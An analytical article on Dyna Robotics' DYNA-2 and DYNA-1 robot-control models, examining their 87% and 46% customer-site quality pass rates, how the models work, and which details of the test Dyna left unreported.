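# DYNA-2 and DYNA-1 at customer sites: the 87% and 46% pass rates

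## What Dyna reported and how the two models work

DYNA-2 is a neural network that controls robot arms. Its maker, the Californian company Dyna Robotics, announced it on 10 August 2026 as the successor to DYNA-1, which controls the robots that Dyna already has working in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. In its press release, Dyna Robotics (2026) reported that DYNA-2 had an 87% quality pass rate in a "zero-shot customer deployment", against 46% for DYNA-1. The quality pass rate is the share of finished items that meet the customer's production standard. "Zero-shot" means that the models had no training data from that customer's site.

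The 87% and 46% pass rates measure how often the robots' completed work was good enough to use. Task success is a separate measure that counts every completed attempt, whatever the quality of the result, and in the same release Dyna puts it at 99.9% for both models. For example, if a robot folds a restaurant napkin and lays it on the stack, that counts as a task success. If the fold is too crooked for the napkin to be used, it also counts as a quality failure, and somebody has to fold it again. A robot could attempt 1,000 napkins, fail to complete one, and still leave about 540 rejects at DYNA-1's pass rate or 130 at DYNA-2's.

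The example simplifies the evidence a little. Dyna Robotics reports the 99.9% task success rate for "real-world evaluations" in general, in which DYNA-2's quality pass rate was 1.55 times DYNA-1's. At the customer site, DYNA-2's pass rate was 1.89 times DYNA-1's (87% versus 46%). The 99.9% and the customer-site pass rates therefore seem to come from different tests, and Dyna does not give a separate task success rate for the site.

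### The company and what it rents out

Lindon Gao, York Yang and Jason Ma founded Dyna in 2024. Gao and Yang had earlier sold Caper AI, a maker of smart shopping carts, to the grocery company Instacart for $350 million, and Ma had been a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Dyna raised $120 million in September 2025 (The Robot Report, *Dyna Robotics closes $120M funding round to scale robotics foundation model*, 2025). *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Business Insider report that by December 2026 the company was in talks to raise another $300 million at a $3 billion valuation.

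Most of Dyna's robots in the field are stationary work cells with two arms. Customers pay a monthly fee per robot, which Faisal says covers the hardware, its maintenance and updates to the model. According to Sacra's company profile, *Dyna Robotics*, a field team installs the unit, maps the workspace with an iPad app and runs a ten-minute calibration. The customer's own staff then load the material and start the robot from a touchscreen.

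That routine doesn't include recording new demonstrations for the model to learn from, which is why a zero-shot figure matters to the business. The installation can stay that short if the model works well on arrival. Otherwise, Dyna has to collect data on site and train the model further for every new customer. Customers have little interest in what kind of model does the work. In TMTPost's *对话Dyna Robotics*, a Chinese-language interview from October 2026, Ma says that they pay for a whole system, of which the model is one part, and that they care about whether the robot can do complex and varied tasks in their own setting.

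In the autumn of 2026, Dyna showed Taku, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) lists loading washers, chopping vegetables and stocking shelves among the jobs the company says it can do. Taku runs Dyna-2.1, a successor to DYNA-2. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a robotics newsletter, Dyna-2.1 follows the changing workload in a room and can interrupt folding when a dryer finishes. The 87% pass rate is for DYNA-2 and predates these developments.

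### Pre-training, post-training and "zero-shot"

Both models went through two stages of training. In pre-training, engineers run a very large body of general material through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. In post-training, the network learns particular tasks, such as folding a towel, from a much smaller stock of robot data. People usually produce that data by teleoperation, which means they steer the arms by remote control while the robot logs its camera images and joint positions. Teleoperation is slow and expensive, and much of the interest in DYNA-2 comes from the hope of needing less of it.

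Engineers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave quite differently, so anyone comparing two models should state which checkpoints they ran.

A zero-shot deployment comes after both stages, at a site that is new to the model, though the job may be familiar. For example, a model trained on thousands of napkins in Dyna's own building is deployed zero-shot if it then folds napkins in a restaurant from which it has no data, where the light, table, cloth and stack height are different. Dyna's technical report, *Dyna-2: A 1-Million-Hour Scaling Law for World-Action Models*, also uses "zero-shot" for scoring pre-trained checkpoints on recorded robot tasks before the checkpoints have been trained on any robot data. Those scores measure how closely predicted movements match recorded ones, and they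 involve no customer.

A zero-shot claim also doesn't mean that a model performs well. Dyna made one for DYNA-1 in 2025, when Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that the model could fold napkins at a customer's site where it had never trained. Dyna later reported a 46% pass rate for DYNA-1 at customer sites.

### DYNA-1: from images and words to movements

DYNA-1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text to answer in words, and training it further to output movements. According to trade-press summaries of the technical report, the DYNA-1 in these comparisons started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with about four billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba released that model in October 2025, but Dyna had already unveiled DYNA-1 in April. The network that scored 46%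 must therefore be a later version, under the same name, of the one that folded napkins that spring, and it is probably a stronger baseline for DYNA-2 than the original would have been.

In a VLA, control runs in a loop:

1. Cameras photograph the workspace, and software cuts the images and the instruction ("fold the napkin") into tokens, small pieces that the network handles as lists of numbers.
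2. The tokens pass through a transformer, a network in whose layers each token can take in information from other tokens. Engineers call this operation attention.
3. From the result the model computes an action chunk. The glossary in NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines this as a short run of k consecutive actions that the model predicts in one call, for instance joint commands and gripper states.
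4. The arms carry out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts over.

Dyna trained the 2025 version with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets feedback on each attempt. The feedback came from a reward model, a second network that scores how well an attempt is going. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Dyna had developed its own reward model. It is less clear whether Dyna trained the version built on Qwen3-VL-4B the same way.

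The weak point of this design is that the vision-language model brings little knowledge of physical motion. It can recognise a napkin and may well be able to tell from a photograph that one corner has folded under, but images and captions contain very little about how far to pull before the hem slides. The network has to learn that from robot data, which is always scarce. NVIDIA calls this shortfall the grounding gap. It also cites work in which the further training on movements erased some of what the vision-language model knew before. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an early rival design, reports in its abstract that VLAs cope well with new objects and words but badly with unfamiliar physical motions in new environments. A customer site is a new environment, and a slightly stiffer napkin calls for a slightly different motion. This fits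 a model that nearly always finishes the fold but gets it right less than half the time, though nobody has shown that it is the cause.

### DYNA-2: predicting frames and movements together

DYNA-2 is a world-action model (WAM), which builds on video generation and learns to predict both future frames and movements. The reasoning is that a network that can generate the next few seconds of a hand folding cloth must have learned something about how cloth behaves. NVIDIA lists this kind of reasoning as a hypothesis because clean comparisons between the two types of model on matched data are lacking. Dyna says it matched training steps and datasets when comparing DYNA-2 with DYNA-1, which makes its results more interesting than the usual product announcement.

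Dyna pre-trained the model on more than a million hours of video that people recorded from their own point of view. Such video has no log of motor commands, so Dyna used stand-in action labels, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* in the newsletter topicqueue. Software tracks the hands in three dimensions and extracts wrist positions and signs of grasping, which serve as the labels. Dyna Robotics describes this as training on "video data alone", which is accurate in that no robot appears in the pre-training data, though the network did imitate movements that software had worked out from the video. Dyna used robot data only in post-training, with at most ten hours for each task in its main series of robot tests.

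DYNA-2 has two transformers, one for video and one for movements. Each has its own weights, and they exchange information through shared attention, an arrangement called a mixture of transformers. Models other than world-action models (WAMs) use it too. Xiaomi's Xiaomi-Robotics-1 couples a Qwen3-VL model to an action network in the same way, as topicqueue notes. DYNA-2 is a WAM because it starts from a video model and keeps predicting video during training.

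According to trade-press summaries of the technical report, the written instruction goes only into the video transformer, so it affects the robot's movements through that network's representation of the scene. The robot's joint positions go directly into the action transformer, which has fewer layers than the video transformer and connects to it early on. Dyna says this design shortens the robot's reaction time without reducing performance.

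Dyna trains both halves by flow matching, a method for teaching a network to turn random noise into something useful. Take a real example from the training data, x₁, which might be a recorded action chunk, and a random draw of the same size, x₀. Then pick a time t between 0 and 1 and mix them:

x(t) = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

At t = 0 the mixture x(t) is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real movement. The straight path from one to the other has a constant velocity, x₁ − x₀. The network takes x(t), the time t and the context (camera images, instruction, joint positions) and predicts this velocity. Training reduces the average squared error of that prediction. This is the most common form of the method, and variants use different paths.

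For example, suppose the recorded movement puts a joint at 30 degrees and the random draw is −10. A quarter of the way along, the mixture is at 0, and the correct velocity is 40. To produce a new movement, the trained network starts from fresh noise and follows the velocities it predicts in small steps until t reaches 1. In the example, it would move from 0 at a velocity of 40 for the remaining three quarters of the time and end at 30.

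Flow matching is useful because there is usually more than one good way to do a task. If half the demonstrators pick up a napkin by the left corner and half by the right, a network that outputs joint angles directly and is trained to minimise its error on them will produce a movement toward the middle, where there is no corner. With flow matching, different noise leads to different complete movements, each of which can be sensible.

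Training DYNA-2 reduces two such errors, one for future video and one for action chunks, and part of the network contributes to both. This sharing is supposed to let video prediction help with control. To predict how the edge of a cloth will drop, the shared layers need to represent information about the cloth's motion, and the action transformer uses the same representation.

### Why DYNA-2 generates no video when it controls a robot

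According to the summaries of the technical report, DYNA-2 produces no future video while it controls the arms. Ma's description in the press release of a model that "imagines how the physical world moves before taking action" is therefore misleading about what happens on the robot.

DYNA-2 can skip video generation at run time because of two rules about which tokens can attend to which. During training, the network processes frames that the cameras have already recorded, noised versions of future frames, and noised movements. The first rule is that action tokens can attend to the recorded frames but not to the future ones. Otherwise, the network could learn to infer the right movement from the true future, and would then fail at a customer site, where the true future isn't available. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) describes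 the same kind of barrier in an earlier model, Fast-WAM, and gives the same reason for it. The second rule is that DYNA-2's video tokens can attend to earlier frames but not later ones, so the representation of the present frame is the same whether or not future frames follow it. Without video generation, the action transformer therefore still has everything it could use in training.

It also saves a lot of time. The full version of Dyna's video generator needs 10.2 seconds on one H100, a high-end NVIDIA chip, to make three seconds of video from three camera views. A robot that waited for this before each movement would be idle most of the time. Dyna has trained a faster version that takes 0.11 seconds, but its videos have somewhat less motion. The policy (the part of the system that turns observations into movements) doesn't use that version either.

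So the "imagining" happens in training, which raises the question of whether a robot loses anything by not doing it while it works. Other designs do both. NVIDIA describes some models that first generate a predicted future and then work out which movements would bring it about, and others that generate video and movements together. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single architecture can run in several of these ways, so skipping the video is optional for a WAM.

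*Fast-WAM* (March 2026) supports Dyna's choice. In controlled comparisons, in simulation and on real robots, a model that learned to predict video but skipped that step at run time performed nearly as well as versions that generated the future video first. Removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. But *iWAM* (November 2026) found that this holds only in familiar conditions. On unseen tasks and in unseen environments, Fast-WAM performed much worse than a model that generates the future video and infers its movements from it. *iWAM* proposes replacing the video with a substitute that takes little compute and keeps the information needed for the movements.

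A zero-shot deployment puts the model in an unseen environment, so the November result should worry Dyna somewhat. But it may not apply to DYNA-2, because Fast-WAM lacked the large-scale pre-training on people or robots handling things that DYNA-2 had, and that pre-training might close the gap by itself. The 87% pass rate doesn't resolve this, because DYNA-2 was compared with a VLA, which doesn't generate video either. A version of DYNA-2 that looked ahead by generating video might have passed more items, or it might have been too slow to keep up with production.

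Dyna has released no weights, code or dataset for DYNA-2, as topicqueue points out, and the technical report is on Dyna's own website. An outsider who wants to check the pass rate has to rent a robot and count how many napkins pass. Xiaomi, by contrast, published its model's weights and benchmark scripts, so anyone with the hardware can rerun the tests and dispute the scores.

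## What DYNA-1 had already done: napkins in 2025, towels in a laundromat

The jump from 46% to 87% is more impressive if DYNA-1 was already a good model, and most of what Dyna had reported about it suggests that it was. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Dyna's robots were in trial production but not yet fully live. DYNA-1 then became known for a test in which it folded napkins for 24 hours. By January 2026, Dyna was claiming more than 200,000 folded towels at one laundromat.

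### The 24-hour napkin run

Dyna unveiled DYNA-1 on 29 April 2025 with a time-lapse video of robot arms folding napkins. The arms had to take a cloth napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin, according to *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025). They repeated this without human intervention, at 60% of human speed and with a success rate of 99.4%.

Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, reports that other robot models tended to level off at around 80% on complex tasks of this kind, compared with DYNA-1's 99.4%. Allinson also reports that Dyna's earlier models became unstable after an hour or two and needed a person to correct them. These comparisons seem to come from Dyna too, but an unattended day of cloth folding was a strong result for early 2025.

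The accounts give different totals for the napkins the robot folded, and none establishes whether they describe the same run. Allinson reports more than 700, and Kaye, in *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours*, reports more than 800. Pierce reports more than 850, as does Jason Ma in a post on X that the website SuperX reproduces. Salesforce Ventures, an investor in Dyna, reports more than 900. The totals of 700, 800 and 850 all come with the same success rate and speed, so they may well describe one run, since a robot that folds 850 napkins has also folded more than 700. Salesforce Ventures gives a 99% success rate and a duration of "over 24 hours". At 850 napkins a day, 900 would take about 25 and a half hours, so its total could come from the same run with a later cut-off or from a different run. Allinson also describes Dyna working up from eight hours of autonomy to a slow 24 hours and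 then to a fast 24 hours, so the lowest total might come from one of the earlier stages.

The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds. If that was 60% of human speed, the person in the comparison took about a minute per napkin, which seems slow for four folds. Dyna may have averaged the person's speed over a whole shift, or the standard may have required careful smoothing. A restaurant worker in a hurry would probably beat the robot by more than the 60% figure suggests.

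Ma's post also lists a quality rating of 4.3 out of 5, "set by the client", so Dyna was already treating quality as separate from success. But we can't tell from an average rating how many napkins a customer would accept. If 30% of the napkins got a 5 and the rest got a 4, the average would be 4.3. Every napkin would pass if the customer accepted a 4 or higher, but only 30% would pass if the customer required a 5.

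### How the reward model trained recovery from errors

A success rate of 99.4% means about five failures in 850 napkins. If each failure had stopped the robot, its chance of getting through all 850 unaided would have been 0.994⁸⁵⁰, or about 1 in 170. The run therefore depended on the robot continuing after mistakes.

Imitation is a poor way to train this. People who record demonstrations mostly do the task correctly, so the data contain few examples of problems such as two napkins stuck together in the gripper. When this happens, the robot's next movement is likely to make things worse, and after a few such movements it can be in a position that no demonstration covers.

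Dyna's answer was the reward model, which scores the robot's attempts. Allinson describes its feedback as "fine-grained", and this matters because a single verdict at the end of an attempt doesn't show which of the many movements spoiled the fold. If the reward model estimates progress throughout, the training algorithm can credit each movement with the change that follows it. In a common form of the method, the reward at step t is

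r(t) = P(t + 1) − P(t)

where P is the estimated progress, from 0 (nothing done) to 1 (finished). For example, suppose that one napkin lifted cleanly off the stack counts as 0.2, and two napkins stuck together count as 0.1. Shaking the second napkin loose then earns a reward of 0.1, and training makes that movement more likely the next time two napkins come up, even if nobody ever demonstrated it. Dyna's own formula may differ, but Ma had worked on a related idea at Google DeepMind. That project, Generative Value Learning, used vision-language models to estimate the value of a robot's situation across more than 300 tasks.

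According to Allinson, Dyna used the reward model to help the robot explore new movements, detect and recover from errors, and build better datasets from its own work. Those datasets reduce the need for teleoperation, because the robot produces them without anyone steering it. Allinson also mentions "runtime learning", which suggests that the reward model stays active while the robot works. It is unclear whether the network's weights change during a shift or the robot just detects a bad grasp and tries again.

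This kind of training might help explain the later 46% pass rate, because it pushes the robot toward whatever the reward model scores highly. If a slightly crooked napkin scores almost as well as a straight one, the robot will learn to finish nearly every napkin without learning to fold them neatly. That would produce a high success rate and a low pass rate, though there's no direct evidence that it happened to DYNA-1.

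### What Dyna claimed about new environments

Dyna claimed at launch that DYNA-1 could fold napkins zero-shot at a customer's site, but gave no pass rate. Two weeks later, Ma posted a video of the model folding on a smooth, reflective metal table, which changed the camera images and how the cloth slid. Ma wrote that the model kept folding and recovered from its mistakes.

In September 2025, Ma reported "100% success" in a live demonstration on stage. Dyna then took the same model to a robotics conference and ran it for the whole event on a robot it had never controlled before. These demonstrations are decent evidence that DYNA-1 could keep working when its surroundings changed, but weaker evidence about the quality of its work, because no customer was counting rejects.

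That month, Dyna's chief executive, Lindon Gao, went further in a statement published by The Robot Report. He said that in new environments the robot "simply works out of the box, with no additional data," but Dyna was collecting additional data in Sacramento at around the same time.

### Monster Laundry

Craig and Michelle Taylor own Monster Laundry, a laundromat in Sacramento that also washes and folds for businesses. They described their DYNA-1 robot, which they call Sophie Swiftfold, in Laundromat Resource's *The Robots are HERE! with Craig and Michelle Taylor*, a podcast recorded around the autumn of 2025. By then, the robot had been in the shop for about two months and was folding towels for seven commercial clients.

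A trainer from Dyna was working there too. Craig Taylor said that the trainer made folds while Dyna recorded the movements and fed them into the model. After that, the robot's work in Sacramento was no longer zero-shot, so its results there don't show how DYNA-1 would perform at a new site without training data from that site. The recordings don't prove that DYNA-1 failed on arrival, because the Taylors wanted their towels folded "the monster way", in several different patterns, and even a good model might need new data for a customer's own pattern.

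Michelle Taylor, a self-described stickler on folding, estimated that about 90% of the seams were perfect. This is the closest figure to a DYNA-1 pass rate from a customer in 2025, but she gave it in conversation, and it counts seams rather than whole towels. The Taylors were also using the robot to promote their shop, with a live stream and local press coverage, so they had a reason to rate it generously.

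The Taylors acknowledged that people who watched the robot said they could fold faster themselves. Craig Taylor said that ordinary folds had become quicker but that awkward situations held up the whole process. For example, the robot sometimes picked up two towels and took a while to detect and discard the second. The Taylors still thought it worthwhile, because washing a load took 25 minutes, drying took 30 and folding took over an hour. An attendant could push a cart of towels over to the robot and start the next load. Craig Taylor calculated that the robot would cover its fee if it folded everything for the commercial clients.

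On 8 January 2026, Dyna Robotics announced on X that its robot at Monster Laundry had folded over 200,000 towels from ten customers in the three months since deployment. Three months is about 92 days, so the robot would have needed to fold roughly 2,170 towels a day. How fast that is depends on the running hours and on the number of robots:

| Running hours per day | Towels per hour | Seconds per towel with one robot | Seconds per towel with two robots |
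|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 242 | 15 | 30 |
| 16 | 136 | 26 | 53 |
| 24 | 91 | 40 | 79 |

According to the podcast, the Taylors had one robot, which ran from about 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. To reach the total on that schedule, it would have had to finish a towel every 15 seconds, seven days a week, which is nearly seven times its napkin pace. Some of the towels needed only one fold, so a big speed-up is believable, but 15 seconds leaves very little time to separate two towels stuck together. The total would be much easier to reach with a second robot, or with the 16-hour day that Dyna has reported for its robots elsewhere. Dyna's post uses both "robots" and "robot" for Monster Laundry and doesn't give the number of robots there.

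Dyna also said that the robot had saved hundreds of hours. If this means fewer than 1,000 hours of folding by hand, a person would take less than 18 seconds per towel. Suppose a person takes 10 seconds and the robot works at 60% of that speed, as in the napkin run. The robot would take about 17 seconds per towel and could fold 200,000 by working ten hours every day. A single robot could therefore have done it, but only if the work went very smoothly. Longer hours or a second robot seem more likely.

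The starting date is also uncertain. Ma listed Sacramento among the live DYNA-1 sites on 15 September, almost four months before the announcement. Counting from that date lowers the rate to about 1,740 towels a day, or one every 19 seconds on the nine-hour schedule.

Dyna didn't report how many of the 200,000 folded towels somebody had to fold again, but people were checking at least some of them. Michelle Taylor mentioned that when an attendant was late to collect finished towels, Dyna's trainer would take them and check them.

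### Five tries to catch a corner

A reporter for the German technology site heise watched one of Dyna's robots fold clothes at CES, the Las Vegas electronics show, in the same week as the towel announcement. *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself* (heise online, 2026) describes the robot as slow, often needing up to five tries to catch a corner of cloth in the basket. The robot then folds the piece into "a perfect rectangle" and lays it on the pile. Heise disclosed that it was a media partner of the show, but the reporter had less at stake than Dyna or the Taylors.

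If each try takes three seconds, five tries take 15 seconds, which is all the time a single robot working nine-hour days had for a whole towel. This makes it harder to believe that one robot reached Dyna's total on that schedule. It doesn't refute the total, because loose clothes in a basket are probably harder to grasp than towels in a cart, and conditions at a trade-show booth differ from those in a laundromat.

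The five tries also show that a robot can struggle and still have a very high success rate. If it misses a corner four times, catches it on the fifth try and finishes the fold, that counts as a success. The missed grasps reduce throughput but not the success rate.

Success is nearly all that matters for some jobs, such as serving canned drinks, where the can only has to reach the guest. In May 2026, Dyna reported that a robot had served over 700 cans of Red Bull in eight hours at an event, with a success rate above 99% and no extra training on site. The post doesn't name the model, but Dyna didn't announce DYNA-2 until three months later.

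By that spring, Dyna's founders were more cautious about new sites. RoboHorizon's *The Robotics Bubble Isn't Demos, It's the Deployment Nightmare* (2026) summarises an essay by York Yang on what the company learned from ten months in production. Yang lists data capture, remote debugging and continuous updates among the things a deployment system needs. That list fits the trainer at Monster Laundry much better than Gao's "no additional data".

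DYNA-1 could have a success rate over 99% and later pass only 46% of the time because the two figures measure different things. That difference doesn't explain why its quality looked so much better in 2025, when a client's ratings averaged 4.3 out of 5 and Michelle Taylor found about 90% of seams perfect. The later customer may have been stricter. Monster Laundry's robot had also learned from folds recorded in the shop, which a zero-shot test doesn't allow, but it is unclear how much of DYNA-1's quality depended on that training.

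## The test at customer sites: 87% against 46%

In Dyna's own facility, almost everything either model produced was good enough for a customer. At customer sites from which neither model had training data, 87% of DYNA-2's finished items met the customer's standard, compared with 46% of DYNA-1's. The test therefore measures how much the quality of each model's work fell at unfamiliar sites.

| Model | Pass rate in Dyna's facility | Pass rate at customer sites | Rejects per 100 items at customer sites |
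|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1 | near 100% | 46% | 54 |
| DYNA-2 | near 100% | 87% | 13 |

DYNA-2 made nearly twice as many good items as DYNA-1 and about a quarter as many rejects. The second figure is more useful to whoever has to redo the rejects.

### How Dyna set up the test

Most of the known details come from trade-press summaries of Dyna's technical report. Dyna gave both models the same post-training budget and ran them zero-shot at the sites. Operators at the sites, who had not helped develop the models, graded them against the customer's own production criteria.

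The equal budgets matter because a model trained on twice as many demonstrations of a fold will probably fold better, whatever its design. Two models given equal amounts of training aren't always trained equally well, because settings that suit one network can work badly for another, but equal amounts remove the most obvious way to favour the new model.

Using the customer's criteria was also a good choice, because a restaurant only cares how the napkin looks on the table. Engineers who write their own criteria know what their robot tends to get wrong, and they can easily end up defining a good fold in a way that allows those mistakes.

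The grading is harder to assess, because "on-site operators" could mean the customer's employees or Dyna's own field staff. At Monster Laundry, Dyna had a trainer in the shop who sometimes checked finished towels. That trainer could count as an on-site operator who took no part in developing the model, yet still work for Dyna. topicqueue notes that Dyna chose the evaluators for its comparison with DYNA-1. This makes the grading less independent than a customer's own inspection would be, though it isn't improper.

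It is also unclear whether the graders knew which model was running. An operator who has heard that the new model is better may be more lenient with its crooked napkins. This could have widened the gap but probably didn't cause all of it. If the two models' work were equally good, an operator who passed every borderline item from DYNA-2 and rejected every one from DYNA-1 would produce a gap of 41 percentage points only if 41 of every 100 items were borderline. If only ten were, the bias would add at most ten points.

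Dyna Robotics doesn't make clear how many sites were involved. Its release gives the two pass rates in a sentence about "a zero-shot customer deployment", but elsewhere claims production-level speed and quality "across new deployment sites". Summaries of the technical report also give the pass rates for customer sites in the plural. Both descriptions would be right if one customer, such as a restaurant chain, had tried the robots in several branches. The singular may also just be loose drafting. Topicqueue points out another small discrepancy, in the training data for a bottle-cap task, which is 13 minutes in the release and roughly ten in the technical report. Until Dyna names the sites, the safest assumption is that the result comes from one customer.

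### What the contrast with Dyna's facility isolates

Both models had pass rates near 100% at Dyna's own facility, a familiar place for them. At customer sites, DYNA-1's rate fell by about 54 points, to 46%, while DYNA-2's fell by about 13, to 87%. If Dyna applied the same standard in its own facility, it is unlikely that DYNA-1 did poorly at customer sites because it had never learned the job properly, or because the customer's standard was beyond what a robot with two grippers can do.

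Lindon Gao said in The Robot Report that the robot works in new environments without additional data. The later test is compatible with that statement if "works" means that the robot completes the task, but DYNA-1 produced a result that a customer could use less than half the time.

Two models can both have pass rates near 100% even when one has much more room for error. According to itcanthink, in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, developers keep returning to tasks such as folding clothes partly because they can saturate them in training with huge amounts of data from constrained settings. When two models both score near 100% this way, the difference between them appears only in harder conditions.

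Suppose a customer accepts a napkin if its edges line up to within 10 millimetres. In Dyna's facility, both models' folds are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres, so 99.9% pass. At the customer's site, something about the place pushes every fold off in the same direction, by an average of m millimetres. If the scatter stays the same, the share of napkins that pass is very nearly

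Φ((T − m) / 3)

where T is the customer's tolerance and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. An offset of 6.6 millimetres produces a pass rate of 87%, and an offset of 10.3 millimetres produces 46%. In this invented case, the whole 41-point gap comes from a difference of less than 4 millimetres.

The same offsets give very different pass rates if the customer is stricter or more lenient:

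| Customer's tolerance | DYNA-1 | DYNA-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 22% | 68% | 46 points |
| 10 mm | 46% | 87% | 41 points |
| 12 mm | 71% | 96% | 25 points |
| 14 mm | 89% | 99% | 10 points |

The robots' movements are identical in every row. Pass rates change quickly when the typical error is close to the tolerance, so both 87% and 46% depend on the tolerance as well as the model. A lenient customer could have been satisfied with DYNA-1. This might partly explain why the model looked so much better in 2025, when Michelle Taylor of Monster Laundry said about 90% of seams were perfect.

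### Changes that spoil a fold without stopping it

Many ordinary differences between two rooms can produce an offset of a few millimetres. None of the following would necessarily stop the robot from folding a napkin and putting it on the pile:

- Light. White cloth on a pale table has little contrast at its edge, and a shadow can look like a hem. The gripper may close a centimetre from the corner, which is good enough to lift the cloth but too far in for a straight fold.
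- Table height. If the table is slightly higher than the ones in the training data, the fingers press into the cloth and drag the lower layer along. If it is slightly lower, they may pick up only the top layer.
- Cloth. Starched cotton springs back after the fold, and polyester slides. A thick hem makes the last fold bulge.
- Camera position. For a camera 80 centimetres from the cloth, a tilt of one degree shifts the apparent position of a corner by about 14 millimetres.

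The camera's effect would usually be smaller than 14 millimetres, because the gripper and the cloth appear in the same image and the model can correct their relative position as they get closer. Dyna's installation also includes a calibration. But a customer's staff may bump the unit while cleaning, and with a tolerance of 10 millimetres, even a small remaining error is enough to cause many rejects.

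Some differences are hard to foresee. Manufacturing Dive describes a case at Fauna Robotics, a startup that Amazon acquired in March. Fauna had used reinforcement learning to train a robot to get up, and this mostly worked on a range of floors. But one office had a very rough, high-friction carpet that interfered with how the robot got up and moved around. Co-founder Josh Merel said that the team then bought a bunch of carpets to find out which kinds caused the most trouble.

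The carpet affected whether the robot could move properly, while Dyna's test measured the quality of finished work. Still, Dyna could follow Fauna's approach and reproduce the site's features one at a time in its own building, to measure how many of the 54 lost points each feature accounts for. For example, it could test the customer's cloth under Dyna's usual light, then Dyna's usual cloth under the customer's light.

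Such runs would also help show whether DYNA-2's advantage comes mainly from its knowledge of how cloth moves or from better perception. The two pass rates are consistent with both explanations. Ye and colleagues found that vision-language-action models have more trouble with unfamiliar motions than with unfamiliar objects. If DYNA-1 has this problem, new cloth should reduce its performance much more than new light does, and DYNA-2's advantage should be largest with the new cloth. If new light reduces performance more, DYNA-2's advantage probably comes mainly from better perception.

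Part of the loss may come from outside the models. In an interview with the podcast Silicon Valley 101, whose transcript TMTPost published, Jason Ma says that when robots aren't ready for real use, the cause is the whole system rather than a lack of legs or hands. For example, he says, programs can compete for resources on the robot's computer. If this delays each new set of movements by a fraction of a second, the cloth will have moved slightly since the model's last image. The two models have different computing needs, so the same fault could affect one more than the other.

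### What Dyna hasn't specified

The release and the trade-press summaries of the technical report omit most of what an outsider would need to repeat the test:

- which task or tasks the robots performed
- how many sites and customers took part
- how many items the operators graded for each model
- the written pass criteria
- which checkpoint of each model ran at the sites
- the order in which the models ran
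- whether the graders knew which model was running
- how fast the robots worked
- how often a person stepped in to help

The order in which the models were tested could matter a lot. If DYNA-1 ran first, the field team had time to find and fix problems, such as a table that was too high or afternoon sun that was too strong, before DYNA-2's turn. The customer's staff would also have become better at loading the cloth. Both changes would favor DYNA-2, even if nobody intended it. If DYNA-2 ran first, they would favor DYNA-1, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one. Alternating the models, for instance every 20 items, would spread such improvements over both.

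Speed matters because a robot can often improve quality by moving more slowly or retrying a grasp. Dyna Robotics claims "production-level speeds" for DYNA-2 at new sites but gives no number. Suppose DYNA-1 finished 60 napkins an hour and DYNA-2 only 30. At pass rates of 46% and 87%, DYNA-1 would produce about 28 good napkins an hour and DYNA-2 about 26, though DYNA-2 would still produce far fewer rejects.

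Human help affects the pass rate less visibly, because the rate counts finished items and may leave out napkins that the robot abandons or that somebody takes out of its grippers. If DYNA-2 gave up on one napkin in ten and 87% of the others passed, only 78% of all the napkins would be usable. These omissions would hardly matter with a task success rate of 99.9%, but that figure may not apply to the customer sites.

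topicqueue describes a recent case in which the missing details decided the result. LeWorldModel is a model from a team that includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and people cite it as evidence that models of its kind can plan. An independent group found that the paper's appendix and the published configuration file set different goals and different limits on the number of steps. The same checkpoint scored 14% under one of these protocols and 84% under the other. A further change to how the goal was set up brought it down to 8%.

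That spread is larger than the gap between Dyna's two models. It doesn't undermine Dyna's comparison if both models went through the same protocol, as the description of the test suggests. But comparing Dyna's 87% with another company's figure wouldn't show which robot is better. Even a later 92% from Dyna would be hard to interpret without the protocol, because it might come from an easier site.

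Dyna probably has most of the missing information. In the transcript on TMTPost, Ma says that the company works hard to know what the model and the robot did each day at a customer's site, and that it does this for every update. With such records, Dyna could very likely look up the number of items, the speed and the human interventions within an afternoon. It could publish the number of items it tested even if the customer asked to remain anonymous or to keep its criteria private.

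### The correction to the release, and "success" in the coverage

Dyna issued the release at noon Eastern time on 10 August 2026. About three and a half hours later, the distribution service PR Newswire posted a corrected version. According to the correction notice, additional details appear at the end of the text, but the only sentence there is "A minor text change has been made."

The notice doesn't identify the change. The headline and opening line of Dyna Robotics' original release match the corrected one, including the slip "over 1 millions hours", so the change was elsewhere. It is unlikely to have affected the customer-site figures, because the summaries of the technical report give the same 87% and 46%, and a company would have trouble calling a new value for one of its main results a minor text change. It could conceivably have affected the wording around the figures, such as "deployment"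 in the singular.

In its release, Dyna keeps the quality pass rate separate from task success, but at least one trade-press summary of the technical report describes the 1.55-fold improvement from a related comparison as a higher "success rate". The technical report may use "success" there to mean that an item passed. But someone who reads only the summary will naturally conclude that DYNA-2 completes more tasks, and may then read 87% and 46% as shares of tasks completed.

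On that reading, the DYNA-1 that Dyna describes hardly ever stops, but more than half of the napkins in its stack aren't good enough, and somebody has to go through the stack to find them. A robot that completed only 46% of its tasks would stop or drop the cloth every couple of minutes, and somebody would have to stand next to it. The same ambiguity makes it hard to compare 87% with the success rates of 97% to 99.9% or more that itcanthink considers necessary for useful work in most real tasks. Both models may already qualify if those rates refer only to completion, but DYNA-2 is still ten points short of the lowest one if they include quality.

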